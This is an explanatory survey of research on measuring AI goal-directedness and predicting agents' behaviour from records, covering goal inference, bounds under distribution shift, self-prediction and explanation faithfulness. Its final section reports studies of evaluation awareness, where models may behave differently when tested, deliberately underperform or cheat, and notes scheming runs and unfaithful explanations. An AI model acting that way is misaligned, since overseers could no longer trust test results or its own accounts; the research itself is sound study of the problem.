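MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a simulated 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach another without falling off a cliff, while gusts of wind sometimes push it towards the edge. They calculated MEG for the reward that defined the task. They also used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour, as an observer who didn't know the goal would have to do.

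They first tested policies that acted optimally except for a fixed proportion of random moves. As that proportion rose from 10% to 50%, the score for the actual reward fell from 2.4 to 0.2, and the score for the best utility function found by the search fell from 26.1 to 2.9. The actual reward therefore predicted the policies' behaviour far less well than the best function found. A likely reason is that an agent trying to avoid the cliff should make most of its mistakes where they do little harm, whereas these policies were just as likely to move randomly beside the cliff as anywhere else.

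In the second experiment, the policies were optimal but the goal region varied from one square to four. The score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. MacDermott and colleagues say the score generally fell because more policies do well when the goal region is large, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The scores for the best utility function found stayed between 32 and 35, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the goal region and so looked as if it wanted only those squares.

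With the larger region, an observer can infer the wrong goal even when the agent behaves perfectly. The agent would be rewarded in any of the goal squares, but the method favours a narrower goal because that goal better predicts the agent's movements. This error doesn't affect predictions in the same world, but it could if someone blocked the nearest squares.

MacDermott and colleagues warn that such searches can also miss the best utility function and give only a lower bound. With one goal square, the search averaged only 34.3, although the actual reward scored 37.8.

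An observer also has to choose which outcomes the goal might concern. If she allows goals about the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, for much the same reason that McGregor and colleagues can find a goal for any deterministic system. MacDermott and colleagues therefore don't recommend measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. If she leaves out the outcome a system actually pursues, its score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues advise treating MEG as a measure of the evidence that the chosen variables provide for a goal, since a lack of evidence doesn't show that a system has no goal.

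### Does a language model try its best?

A system may reach its goal only half the time because it isn't trying or because the task is too hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

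Some studies give the model its goal in the instructions, so they measure how fully it pursues a known goal rather than identifying an unknown one.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of up to five simulated blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. In a separate test, it only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers use the errors from that test to simulate which blocks the model would choose if it measured just as carefully while building. Suppose towers built from random blocks average 15 centimetres and towers built from the simulated choices average 17. A model whose actual towers average 16.5 centimetres achieves 1.5 of the 2 centimetres of expected improvement, so its goal-directedness (GD) is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75.

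In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the harder versions, it also had to build the towers while 20% of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes appeared in the updates.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most didn't fully use their abilities, and often measured the blocks too few times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a goal-directedness (GD) of 1. Models that scored well on one task tended to score well on others. Motivational prompts helped only somewhat.

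A low score may not show a lack of motivation. Combining several skills may be a separate ability, and a model that lacks it could do badly on the combined task even if it were fully motivated. The study also left out models that reason at length before answering, because they often made up the results of their own actions. Such models have since become much more common, so these scores are a poor guide to the systems of 2026.

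*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that repeated failure may reflect limited ability. It tested whether an agent behaved consistently when its task changed in ways that shouldn't matter. The agent coped with changes that left the difficulty the same, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. The study also used probes to look for information about the goal in the agent's activations, which could help when behaviour alone is ambiguous.

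### The eye of the beholder

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. On this view, a score describes how well a system fits the observer's model of it, not a property of the system itself.

Some of their examples are less damaging than they suggest. In one, the mouse is in a grid without any cheese, where every behaviour gets a MEG of zero. Since zero is also the highest possible score there, they say that all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. But zero is more naturally read as no evidence about whether the mouse likes cheese, which an experimenter should test with cheese in the grid.

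They also tried to read goals directly from neural networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. That program did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, but the experiment is weak evidence for this, because information that is hard to find in a network's parameters may be much easier to find in its activations while it runs. Li and colleagues found a representation of the Othello board that way.

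Their question about how specific a goal is seems more important. A mouse that heads for a piece of mozzarella might want that piece, any mozzarella, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter can separate some of these goals by offering it cheddar or feeding it first, but there will always be finer distinctions she hasn't tested. Dennett accepted this indeterminacy. It doesn't matter as long as the remaining goals lead to the same predictions in the situations she cares about.

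Another of their objections concerns agents that respond to each other. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows. An observer can often avoid this problem by treating the second mouse's habits as part of the first mouse's environment. This works only while those habits stay the same, so the objection still applies to AI systems that keep adapting as they negotiate with people or each other.

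The best reply to their main claim is that a measurement can depend on an observer's choices and still be objective once she has made them. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track, and both are objective. Similarly, an observer chooses which outcomes and goals to consider, but what she hopes to find doesn't affect how well those goals predict the system's behaviour. Another observer who makes the same choices will get the same MEG. A report that a system has a goal-directedness of 0.53 bits is therefore incomplete unless it states the outcomes, the goals and the environment.

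If this reply is right, a measured score can still be informative about a system, even though there may be no single number for how goal-directed the system is and no unique goal behind its behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that such measures may be useful, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

Some researchers would prefer to observe agents in realistic simulations without attributing goals to them. This is a sensible way to find dangerous behaviour before a system is in use, but a developer who has watched a robot in a thousand simulated buildings still needs a reason to expect similar behaviour in the next one. If the robot went to the charger in every building, that is a reason to expect it to do so again. A developer who reasons this way has already described the robot's behaviour in terms of a goal, which is to reach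 the charger.

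## How far do inferred beliefs and goals fix behaviour in a new situation?

A robot that went to its charger in a thousand buildings will probably do so in the next one if that building resembles the others in the features that affected the robot's behaviour. An observer may not know which features those are. Several combinations of beliefs and goals can explain the same record equally well and still lead to different behaviour in a new building. Philosophers call this underdetermination.

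### Two robots with the same record

Suppose two delivery robots often carry parcels from room 2 to room 6. The routes through room 3 and room 5 are equally long, but both robots always go through room 5. The first robot wants to arrive quickly and believes that the door between rooms 3 and 6 is jammed. The second believes that every door works, but it wants to stay out of room 3. Someone who watched them for a year couldn't tell which robot had which belief and goal.

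The caretaker locks the door between rooms 2 and 5, and tells both robots that a carpenter has repaired the door between rooms 3 and 6. The first robot goes east through room 3, while the second makes a detour west through rooms 1, 4 and 5. The caretaker had to make both changes to get the robots to take different routes. If he had only locked the door, both would have made the detour, and if he had only mentioned the repair, both could have kept going through room 5.

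Watching for longer doesn't help if nothing new happens. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves this for any two possible worlds that produce the same records but call for different actions. A method that relies only on the records must be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds, because its probabilities of choosing the two actions can't add up to more than 1. An experiment or a reliable statement of preferences can distinguish the worlds.

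*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that any finite set of tests of a language model leaves some hypotheses that agree on every tested case and disagree elsewhere. The argument depends on the assumption that the observer has to take all such hypotheses seriously. If she had a good reason to dismiss the idea that a robot wants to stay out of room 3, she could learn much more from its past deliveries.

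### Goals and planning errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that one can't separate an agent's goals from its planning errors by choosing the simplest explanation, which is the usual way to rule out far-fetched ones. They wrote about AI systems that have to infer what people want, but the argument applies to any agent that might plan badly.

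They describe an agent by a reward function R, which represents its goals, and a planner p, which turns goals into a policy, so that p(R) = π. With a suitable planner, any reward function can produce any policy. If a robot goes to its charger every evening, for example, at least four explanations fit:

- It wants to recharge and plans well.
- It wants to avoid the charger, but always picks the worst action for achieving its goal.
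- It wants nothing, and follows the same rule whatever its goals are.
- In every situation, it wants to do exactly what it does.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A program that outputs an explanation's planner and reward function needs only a small addition to output the policy, because it can apply the planner to the reward function. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. A program that outputs the policy also needs only a small addition to output the third or fourth explanation, so these two are among the simplest. The second explanation is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses the signs of the planner and the reward function.

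They also argue, but do not prove, that a reasonable account of a person's goals and biases is more complex than the empty explanations. Such an account would have to specify each bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about which choices are rational.

This part of the argument is open to doubt. The shortest way to generate a person's behaviour might be to start from her values and biases, in which case the reasonable account would be about as simple as the empty ones. The same reasoning seems to apply to physics, because a physicist could replace the laws of nature and the starting conditions with a single law that lists everything that happens, yet few people conclude that physicists can't identify the laws. But if the accounts were equally simple,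 the observer would still have no reason to choose between them, and the problem of the reversed signs doesn't depend on the disputed step.

The result doesn't limit prediction in the original environment, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy. But not knowing which explanation is correct matters if she wants to help the agent, because she can't rule out that her help does great harm by the agent's own standards. It also matters if the agent's planning changes. If an engineer removed all the robot's planning errors, it would still go to its charger under the first explanation but start to avoid it under the second.

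### What added assumptions can do

People constantly infer each other's preferences, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. A later post, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, argues that these can be simple. For example, an observer might assume that agents rarely make mistakes in easy choices. If she saw a robot go to its charger, she could then reject the explanation that it wanted to avoid the charger but failed, because avoiding it would be easy.

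Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour usually assume a particular planner, such as one that chooses better actions with higher probability. That removes the confusion between goals and errors, but many reward functions still fit. Suppose the charger is always on the left of a junction, and a robot turns left 90% of the time. An observer could say that the robot values reaching the charger, or she could assign a reward of log 0.9 to turning left and log 0.1 to turning right. A planner that chooses actions in proportion to the exponential of their reward then turns left 90% of the time. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that the logarithm of the policy always works as a reward for such a planner. If someone moves the charger to the right and the robot notices, the first explanation predicts that it will turn left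 10% of the time, and the second still predicts 90%.

According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model with a wrong assumption can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what happens after a change. The paper also describes ways to avoid this error. If an observer sees the same agent in two environments where the same actions have sufficiently different effects, she can work out its rewards up to a constant. If she already knows its rewards, she can work out its beliefs instead. For instance, professional tennis players want to win, so researchers could infer from their serves how the players thought each way of serving affected their chances.

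### Known goals and unknown beliefs

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) is the most detailed study of what remains uncertain. It makes strong assumptions of this kind, namely that the observer knows the agent's goal and that the agent plans perfectly. It then examines how much the agent's unknown beliefs could affect what it does in a new situation.

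They assume that a world model guides the agent, meaning that the agent always chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to that model. The model is a structural causal model, a set of rules for how each variable depends on the others and on hidden factors. The agent needn't contain anything that looks like these rules, as long as the rules reproduce its behaviour.

The observer has unlimited records from the training environment, covering what the agent knew, what it did and how well things turned out. The agent has tried every action often enough for the observer to know how well each one works there. Bellot and colleagues also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the results of each action there are correct.

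A distribution shift here is a change in the rules for some variables, while the other rules stay the same. The simplest case, written do(z), fixes a variable Z at a value z, regardless of what would normally determine it. The agent knows about the change. A trained system that didn't know, and whose inputs looked the same as before, would follow its old policy, so the observer could predict its behaviour from the records.

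### The medical AI

Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure, which is either higher or lower, also affects the outcome. Patients fall into five equally common types, but nobody can tell which type a patient is. Doctors now want to use the system for patients who take a second drug, which holds everyone's blood pressure at the higher level. The last two columns show which treatments would work for those patients according to two world models.

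| Type | Usual blood pressure | Works without the drug | Works with the drug, first model | Works with the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | higher | B | B | B |
| **2** | lower | B | neither | A |
| **3** | lower | A | B | A |
| **4** | higher | both | both | both |
| **5** | lower | neither | B | A |

Without the drug, B works for 60% of patients and A for 40%. Among patients whose blood pressure is naturally higher, B always works and A works half the time. An observer would probably expect the system to choose B for everyone on the drug.

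Under the first model, the system would choose B, because B works for 80% of these patients and A for 20%. Under the second, it would choose A, which works for 80% while B works for 40%. Both models fit the training records exactly. They differ only in what the drug does to patients of types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure was never at the higher level during training.

### How the bound works

Bellot and colleagues define the preference gap Δ as the expected utility of one action minus that of another in the new situation, according to the agent's own model. The gap for B over A is 0.6 under the first model and −0.4 under the second. The observer can rule out an action only if some alternative has higher expected utility under every model that fits the records.

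To find the lowest possible gap between an action d and an alternative d*, she imagines the worst case for d. In every case where Z would not have had the value z by itself, d fails and d* succeeds. If success counts as 1, failure counts as 0 and the agent receives no other information about the case, this gives

Δ ≥ P_d(z, success) + P_{d*}(z, failure) − 1.

The first term is the proportion of all training cases given d in which Z already had the value z and d succeeded. The second is the proportion of cases given d* in which Z had that value and d* failed. For the medical system, the lowest possible advantage of B over A is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. The lowest possible advantage of A over B is 0 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both bounds are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

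This bound is tight, meaning that some model that fits the records reaches it. The second model in the table does so for B. A better calculation therefore couldn't narrow the range without more information.

If the agent also sees some information c before it acts, such as a patient's symptoms, the calculation needs three numbers for each action. Among the training cases with that action, n is the proportion in which the agent saw c and Z had the value z, m is the average utility in those cases (between 0 and 1), and u is the proportion in which Z did not have the value z. The observer can rule out d* if and only if some other action d satisfies

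n_d m_d / (n_d + u_d) > (n_{d*} m_{d*} + u_{d*}) / (n_{d*} + u_{d*}).

The left side is the worst that d could do on any model that fits the records, and the right side is the best that d* could do. The denominators are needed because fixing blood pressure might also change how many patients have those symptoms. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if she can rule out all but one. With only two treatments, the two definitions are equivalent.

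### When can the observer rule something out?

The simpler formula shows how much experience of the new condition the agent needs. Suppose its actions don't affect Z, as a treatment wouldn't affect a blood pressure reading taken beforehand. The observer can then rule out d* if

P(z) × (1 + advantage of d over d*) > 1,

where the advantage is the difference in success rates among training cases that already had the value z. It can't exceed 1, so the observer can't rule out anything unless the new condition already held in more than half of the training cases. B's advantage among patients with higher blood pressure is 0.5, so more than two thirds of all patients would need to have had higher blood pressure. In the example only 40% did.

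If the figure had been 90%, and B had worked for 95% of those patients and A for 30%, the left side would have been 0.9 × 1.65, or about 1.49. B's advantage would then have been at least about 0.49 on every possible model, and the observer could have been sure that the system wouldn't choose A.

Predictions about particular groups need even more experience. If only one patient in ten has both a symptom and higher blood pressure, more than 90% of all patients must have higher blood pressure before she can rule out any treatment for patients with that symptom. These guarantees therefore cover new situations that are mostly familiar. An agent facing something it met in one of twenty training cases could choose either way.

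The bounds are so wide partly because they cover every model that fits, however implausible. In the second model, raising a patient's blood pressure with a drug makes A work for everyone whose pressure was lower, even though A works for only half of the patients with naturally higher pressure. A doctor who thought this very unlikely would reasonably choose B. Bellot and colleagues don't assign probabilities to models, which they call a possible limitation. An observer who only wants the best guess should use such probabilities, but her prediction will be only as good as her reasons for choosing them. The bounds are more useful to someone who has to guarantee that a system won't take a particular harmful action.

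### Changes that nobody has described exactly

In the example, everyone knows what the second drug does to blood pressure, but often people know only that something will be different, for instance because a hospital in another city has different patients. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns which variables will change but not how, the observer can't rule out any action, whatever the records contain. The preference gap could be anything from −1 to 1, because the agent might interpret the change in any way.

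She can do better if she and the agent both know how common each kind of case will be. Suppose the system moves to a hospital with older patients, 90% of whom have higher blood pressure. For the patients in that group, the lowest possible advantage of B over A is

1 − (2 − P_B(z, success) − P_A(z, failure)) / 0.9,

which is about −0.56. If the proportion were 100%, the answer would be −0.4 again, as with the drug. Unlike the earlier bounds, this one isn't tight, so the system might be predictable even when the formula doesn't show it.

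Behaviour reveals even less about some of an agent's other beliefs. On one definition, a decision is fair to a patient if it would have been just as good for her had she belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that no record of behaviour can show whether an agent believes its decisions are fair in this sense. It is somewhat easier to infer the agent's beliefs about harm, meaning whether the patient would have done better with the other treatment, because a record of behaviour puts bounds on how much harm the agent expects.

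### What narrows the range

An experiment helps most when it reproduces part of the change. Suppose the new patients will take the second drug and also follow a strict diet. If 60% of the training patients had higher blood pressure and, independently, 60% followed the diet, only 36% had both, so the observer couldn't rule out anything. If the agent has also learned from a trial in which everyone took the drug, only the diet is still unfamiliar. Since 60% of the trial patients followed it, the observer could rule out a treatment whose success rate among them was more than 67 percentage points lower. Bellot and colleagues prove that adding such a trial never makes the bounds wider.

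Knowledge of causes can replace some experiments. If the medical system believed that no hidden factor affected both blood pressure and recovery, it would expect patients on the drug to do as well as patients with naturally higher pressure. B would then have an advantage of exactly 0.5, and the system would choose it. The paper uses a weaker version of this assumption, which narrows the range of possible advantages but doesn't reduce it to a single value. Either version helps predict the agent's behaviour only if the agent shares it, because the agent acts on its own beliefs, even false ones.

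Loosening the paper's assumptions has the opposite effect. The lowest possible advantages are then:

| What the observer assumes about the medical system | B over A | A over B |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct beliefs and a known goal** | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| **Beliefs that may be off by up to 0.1** | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| **A goal that only roughly matches the known one** | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| **Nothing about how its goal relates to the known one** | −1 | −1 |

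In the third row, the system pursues its own notion of health. When the official measure indicates that a patient is healthy, the system's notion agrees at least 90% of the time. The last row shows how much the prediction depends on knowing the agent's goal. If the observer didn't know the goal, even perfect knowledge of the agent's beliefs about its training environment would not help predict its choice.

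When the goal is known, the observer can also vary the new situation and note when the agent's choice changes. The theorems about general agents recover a world model this way. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that switches from one treatment to another as a hidden factor becomes more common. But this method requires seeing how the agent reacts to changes, which the observer can't do from the training records alone.

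Access to an agent's internals can help identify its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a very strong hand and calling a bet from Bob, who has been betting with great confidence. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. These opposite goals lead to the same action. Someone who could read the procedure she followed would see whether she estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when those chances are good or when they are bad.

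This works only if the reader knows what the parts of the procedure stand for. A variable labelled "chance of winning" might measure something else, and the activations of a neural network have no labels. Probes like those used on the Othello networks can supply some labels, but a probe trained on familiar cases may not work in the unfamiliar ones she cares about.

### Agents without one coherent model

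All these bounds assume that one model guides everything the agent does. Bellot and colleagues accept that some systems may not be rational and consistent enough for this. Their causal models generally exclude feedback, so the bounds may be unreliable for something like a thermostat. The bounds also don't cover agents that follow fixed rules, such as a system trained never to take certain harmful actions, however high their expected utility.

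Asking a language model what it believes and what it would do may not avoid these problems, because its words may not match its actions. Bellot and colleagues therefore don't use such answers. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a way to check whether an agent's words and actions match. If an agent's stated beliefs are the ones that guide its actions, then those beliefs must account for any relationship between its actions and the truth.

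Suppose a delivery robot run by a language model says on many mornings that a certain door is locked with probability 0.7. If the robot avoids the door more often on the mornings when it is locked, its actions must depend on information that its answer left out. No goal could explain this pattern if the robot were acting on a belief of 0.7. The test can count against stated beliefs but not for them, because a robot that ignored both the door and its own answers would also pass.

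An agent might also use different models for different tasks. Suppose a robot plans its deliveries with an accurate floor plan, but follows an old list of moves to its charger when the battery is low. An observer who had seen only the deliveries would conclude that the robot had accurate beliefs about every door. If the caretaker then locked a door on the way to the charger, the observer would predict, on every model that fits those deliveries, that the robot wouldn't keep pushing against it. But the robot would keep pushing when its battery was low.

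## How well have trained AI systems been predicted in practice?

The bounds on an agent's behaviour in a new situation cover every set of beliefs that fits its record. Forecasters usually need less certainty than this and can accept some wrong predictions if they know roughly how often to expect them. They can estimate that error rate by predicting what real systems will do and counting their mistakes. Researchers have done this with small simulated agents and with language models.

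### A network that watches other agents

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network called ToMnet to predict what other agents would do. Psychologists use "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. ToMnet learned how agents behave from examples, without a built-in assumption that they plan well.

The agents moved around an 11-by-11 grid with walls and four coloured objects, and an episode ended when the agent took an object. ToMnet has three parts. The first summarises what an agent did in earlier episodes, which may reveal its favourite object. The second summarises what the agent has done so far in the current episode. The third combines both summaries with the current state of the grid to predict the agent's next move, the object it will take and the squares it will visit.

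A single earlier episode could be very informative. If an agent had gone out of its way to reach a distant orange object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would head for the orange object again from anywhere in a new grid. If the agent had instead taken the nearest object, ToMnet predicted that it would generally take a nearby one again, whatever its colour.

The harder test used agents that were themselves neural networks. Some were blind, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. The researchers trained ToMnet on 120 of these agents and tested it on 120 others. Without either summary, ToMnet typically gave an agent's actual move a probability of about 33%, compared with 20% for a random guess among the five possible actions. With both summaries, the probability rose to 48%. (These are geometric averages calculated from the published scores.) When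 the researchers shuffled the summaries, so that ToMnet predicted each agent from the behaviour of others, the probability fell to 13%.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also created situations in which agents had false beliefs. Each agent had to visit a star before taking its favourite object. When it reached the star, the four objects had a one in ten chance of swapping places. The agent could see only two squares in each direction, so it often missed the swap and went back to where it had last seen its object. Psychologists test children with a similar story. Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The child has to say where Sally will look.

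ToMnet predicted that agents would react strongly to swaps they could see and much less to swaps they couldn't, even when its training included no swaps. Its input covered the whole grid, so it would have predicted badly if it had treated the agents as seeing the whole grid too. But it was imprecise about how far agents could see, and it overestimated how much distant swaps would affect their next moves.

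In another version, ToMnet predicted where each agent would report that the objects were. These reports came from a separate output that did not affect the agent's moves, so predicting them correctly is weaker evidence about the beliefs that guided the agent.

The 120 test agents were new to ToMnet, but they had the same designs and training as the first 120 and moved around the same kind of grid. In a simpler experiment with agents that moved at random, each with its own fixed probabilities, ToMnet did worse on kinds of agent it hadn't trained on. A developer using this method would therefore need records of many agents similar to her own, which she may not have if her system is the first of its kind.

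### Predicting success from a question's demands

Language models do too many kinds of task for anyone to observe them on every one. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to predict from a question's demands whether a model will answer it correctly.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, usually from 0 to 5, following a written description of each level. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. The question about Sally's marble might score 4 for reasoning about other minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess, so a multiple-choice question with four options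 gets 75%. On a sample of questions, GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers use the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. They plot the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit a smooth curve that falls as the demand rises. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For example, Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences. A model's 18 abilities form its ability profile.

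Unlike an average score, an ability measured this way shouldn't depend on the mix of questions. Llama answered 62% of the natural science questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest ones would lower its average to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

An observer can use the profile to make simple predictions, such as that a model with an ability of 2 in logical reasoning will probably fail a question that demands 4. For their main results, however, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each language model. Each predictor learned from the 19 ratings of each question and whether the model had answered it correctly, then estimated the model's chance of success on other questions. The results therefore support the ratings more directly than they support the profiles.

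The researchers scored the predictors by AUROC, which is the probability that a predictor gives a random question the model got right a higher chance of success than a random question it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. Using a model's average score as the predictor also gives 0.5, because every question gets the same chance. Two other predictors, included for comparison, used the text of the question. One averaged numerical representations of its words, and the other was a small language model trained to make these predictions. The table shows averages over 15 language models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

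| Questions | Demand ratings | Word averages | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar tasks** | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| **New tasks** | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| **New benchmarks** | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the predictor based on demand ratings did no better than the trained language model, although it took four seconds to train instead of 300 hours. It did better on unfamiliar questions. The predicted chances of success differed from actual success rates by about one percentage point on average for familiar tasks and four for new benchmarks.

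Even so, a score of 0.75 means the predictor ranks the two questions in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. The decline was steeper for models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. The researchers attribute the decline to gaps in the range of questions and a shortage of very hard ones. The shortage is probably a worse problem for the models of 2026, because a predictor can't learn where a model fails from questions the model nearly always gets right.

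The method also predicts only whether a model will succeed. An observer who knows that a model has a high chance of answering a chemistry question correctly can't infer from this whether it will agree to answer, or what it will do if nobody checks. Predicting these things would require scales for values and propensities, which Zhou and colleagues encourage other researchers to add.

### Can a model predict itself?

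A language model might be able to predict itself better than an observer can, because it contains everything that produces its answers. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Looking Inward* by asking models about their own answers to hypothetical prompts. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its answer would be, or whether it would choose the option that makes more money. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

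Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. If the examples contained all the useful information, GPT-4o, the more capable model, should have predicted Llama at least as well as Llama predicted itself. But on new sets of prompts, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time and GPT-4o predicted it only 31.8% of the time. With the roles swapped, GPT-4o predicted itself 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted it 36.6%. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour hardly helped.

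In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave it no new examples of self-prediction. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

The advantage disappeared on the more practical question of whether a model would change its answer if the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 76.5%. When predicting some features of long responses, such as the main character's name in a story, the models also did no better than guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by working out its answer internally and then reading off the feature in question, which it could do for a single word but not for a whole story.

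Researchers still disagree about why the models predicted themselves better. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objection that models are generally better at predicting models similar to them, and that every model is most similar to itself. The paper interprets the results to mean that a model has privileged access to the concepts it has learned, but says these experiments don't show it monitoring its own thinking. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) also treats privileged access and monitoring as separate conditions for introspection. Someone who only wants accurate predictions doesn't need to settle this, but does need to know whether the advantage extends to the situations they care about.

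Evidence on privileged access is limited, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results as mixed. In one negative result, models' statements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

### Do explanations help an observer?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanations help other models predict its answers. A model might say whether a patient had heart disease and explain why. Five other language models then predicted the first model's answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects, such as age, once with the explanation and once without it.

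The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions. Explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the prediction errors. A model's own explanations helped more than other models' explanations of the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

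However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, though anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would go straight on again.

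*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied unexpected behaviour by models, mostly in response to real users' prompts. For example, one user's program contained a function that picks a random number, with inputs called "max" and "min". The language model Gemma 3 misstated the range of possible numbers in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

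Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then received the original conversation and predicted whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. In some trials it could also use one of three tools that translate a model's activations into words or labelled features. None of the tools improved its predictions or those of models from two other companies. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never whether one caused the other.

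An observer may have to change a network's activations to find out what they cause, as with the probes on the Othello network. Karvonen and colleagues did not let their predictor make such changes, because it could then have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Their result shows only that reading a model's internals with these tools didn't help prediction, not that access to the internals is useless for it.

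The researchers had more success training models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. The improvement carried over to prompts from a source not used in training. The researchers do not claim that the models did this through introspection.

### When a system recognises a test

Many predictions about AI systems are based on how they behaved in tests. Test results can mislead if a system has evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a language model has refused every harmful request in a thousand tests. It might refuse such requests everywhere, or only when it judges that it is being tested. Both explanations fit the results, but they lead to opposite predictions about what it will do in use.

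The observer also can't assume that a system behaves better in tests. The system might behave worse because it thinks that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. In a test of its abilities, it might deliberately do badly, which would make its ability profile too low, or use what it knows about the test to cheat, which would make the profile too high.

Some of the evidence comes from models that write out their reasoning. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being in an evaluation in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Anthropic reported a rise from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The three results come from different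 tests, so the levels aren't comparable, but the last two show awareness increasing with training.

Counting such remarks gives only a lower limit, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *EvalDetectBench* therefore has a model read a record of a conversation or coding session and answer up to five direct questions about whether the record came from a test or from real use. The benchmark contains 413 records of tests and 333 of real use.

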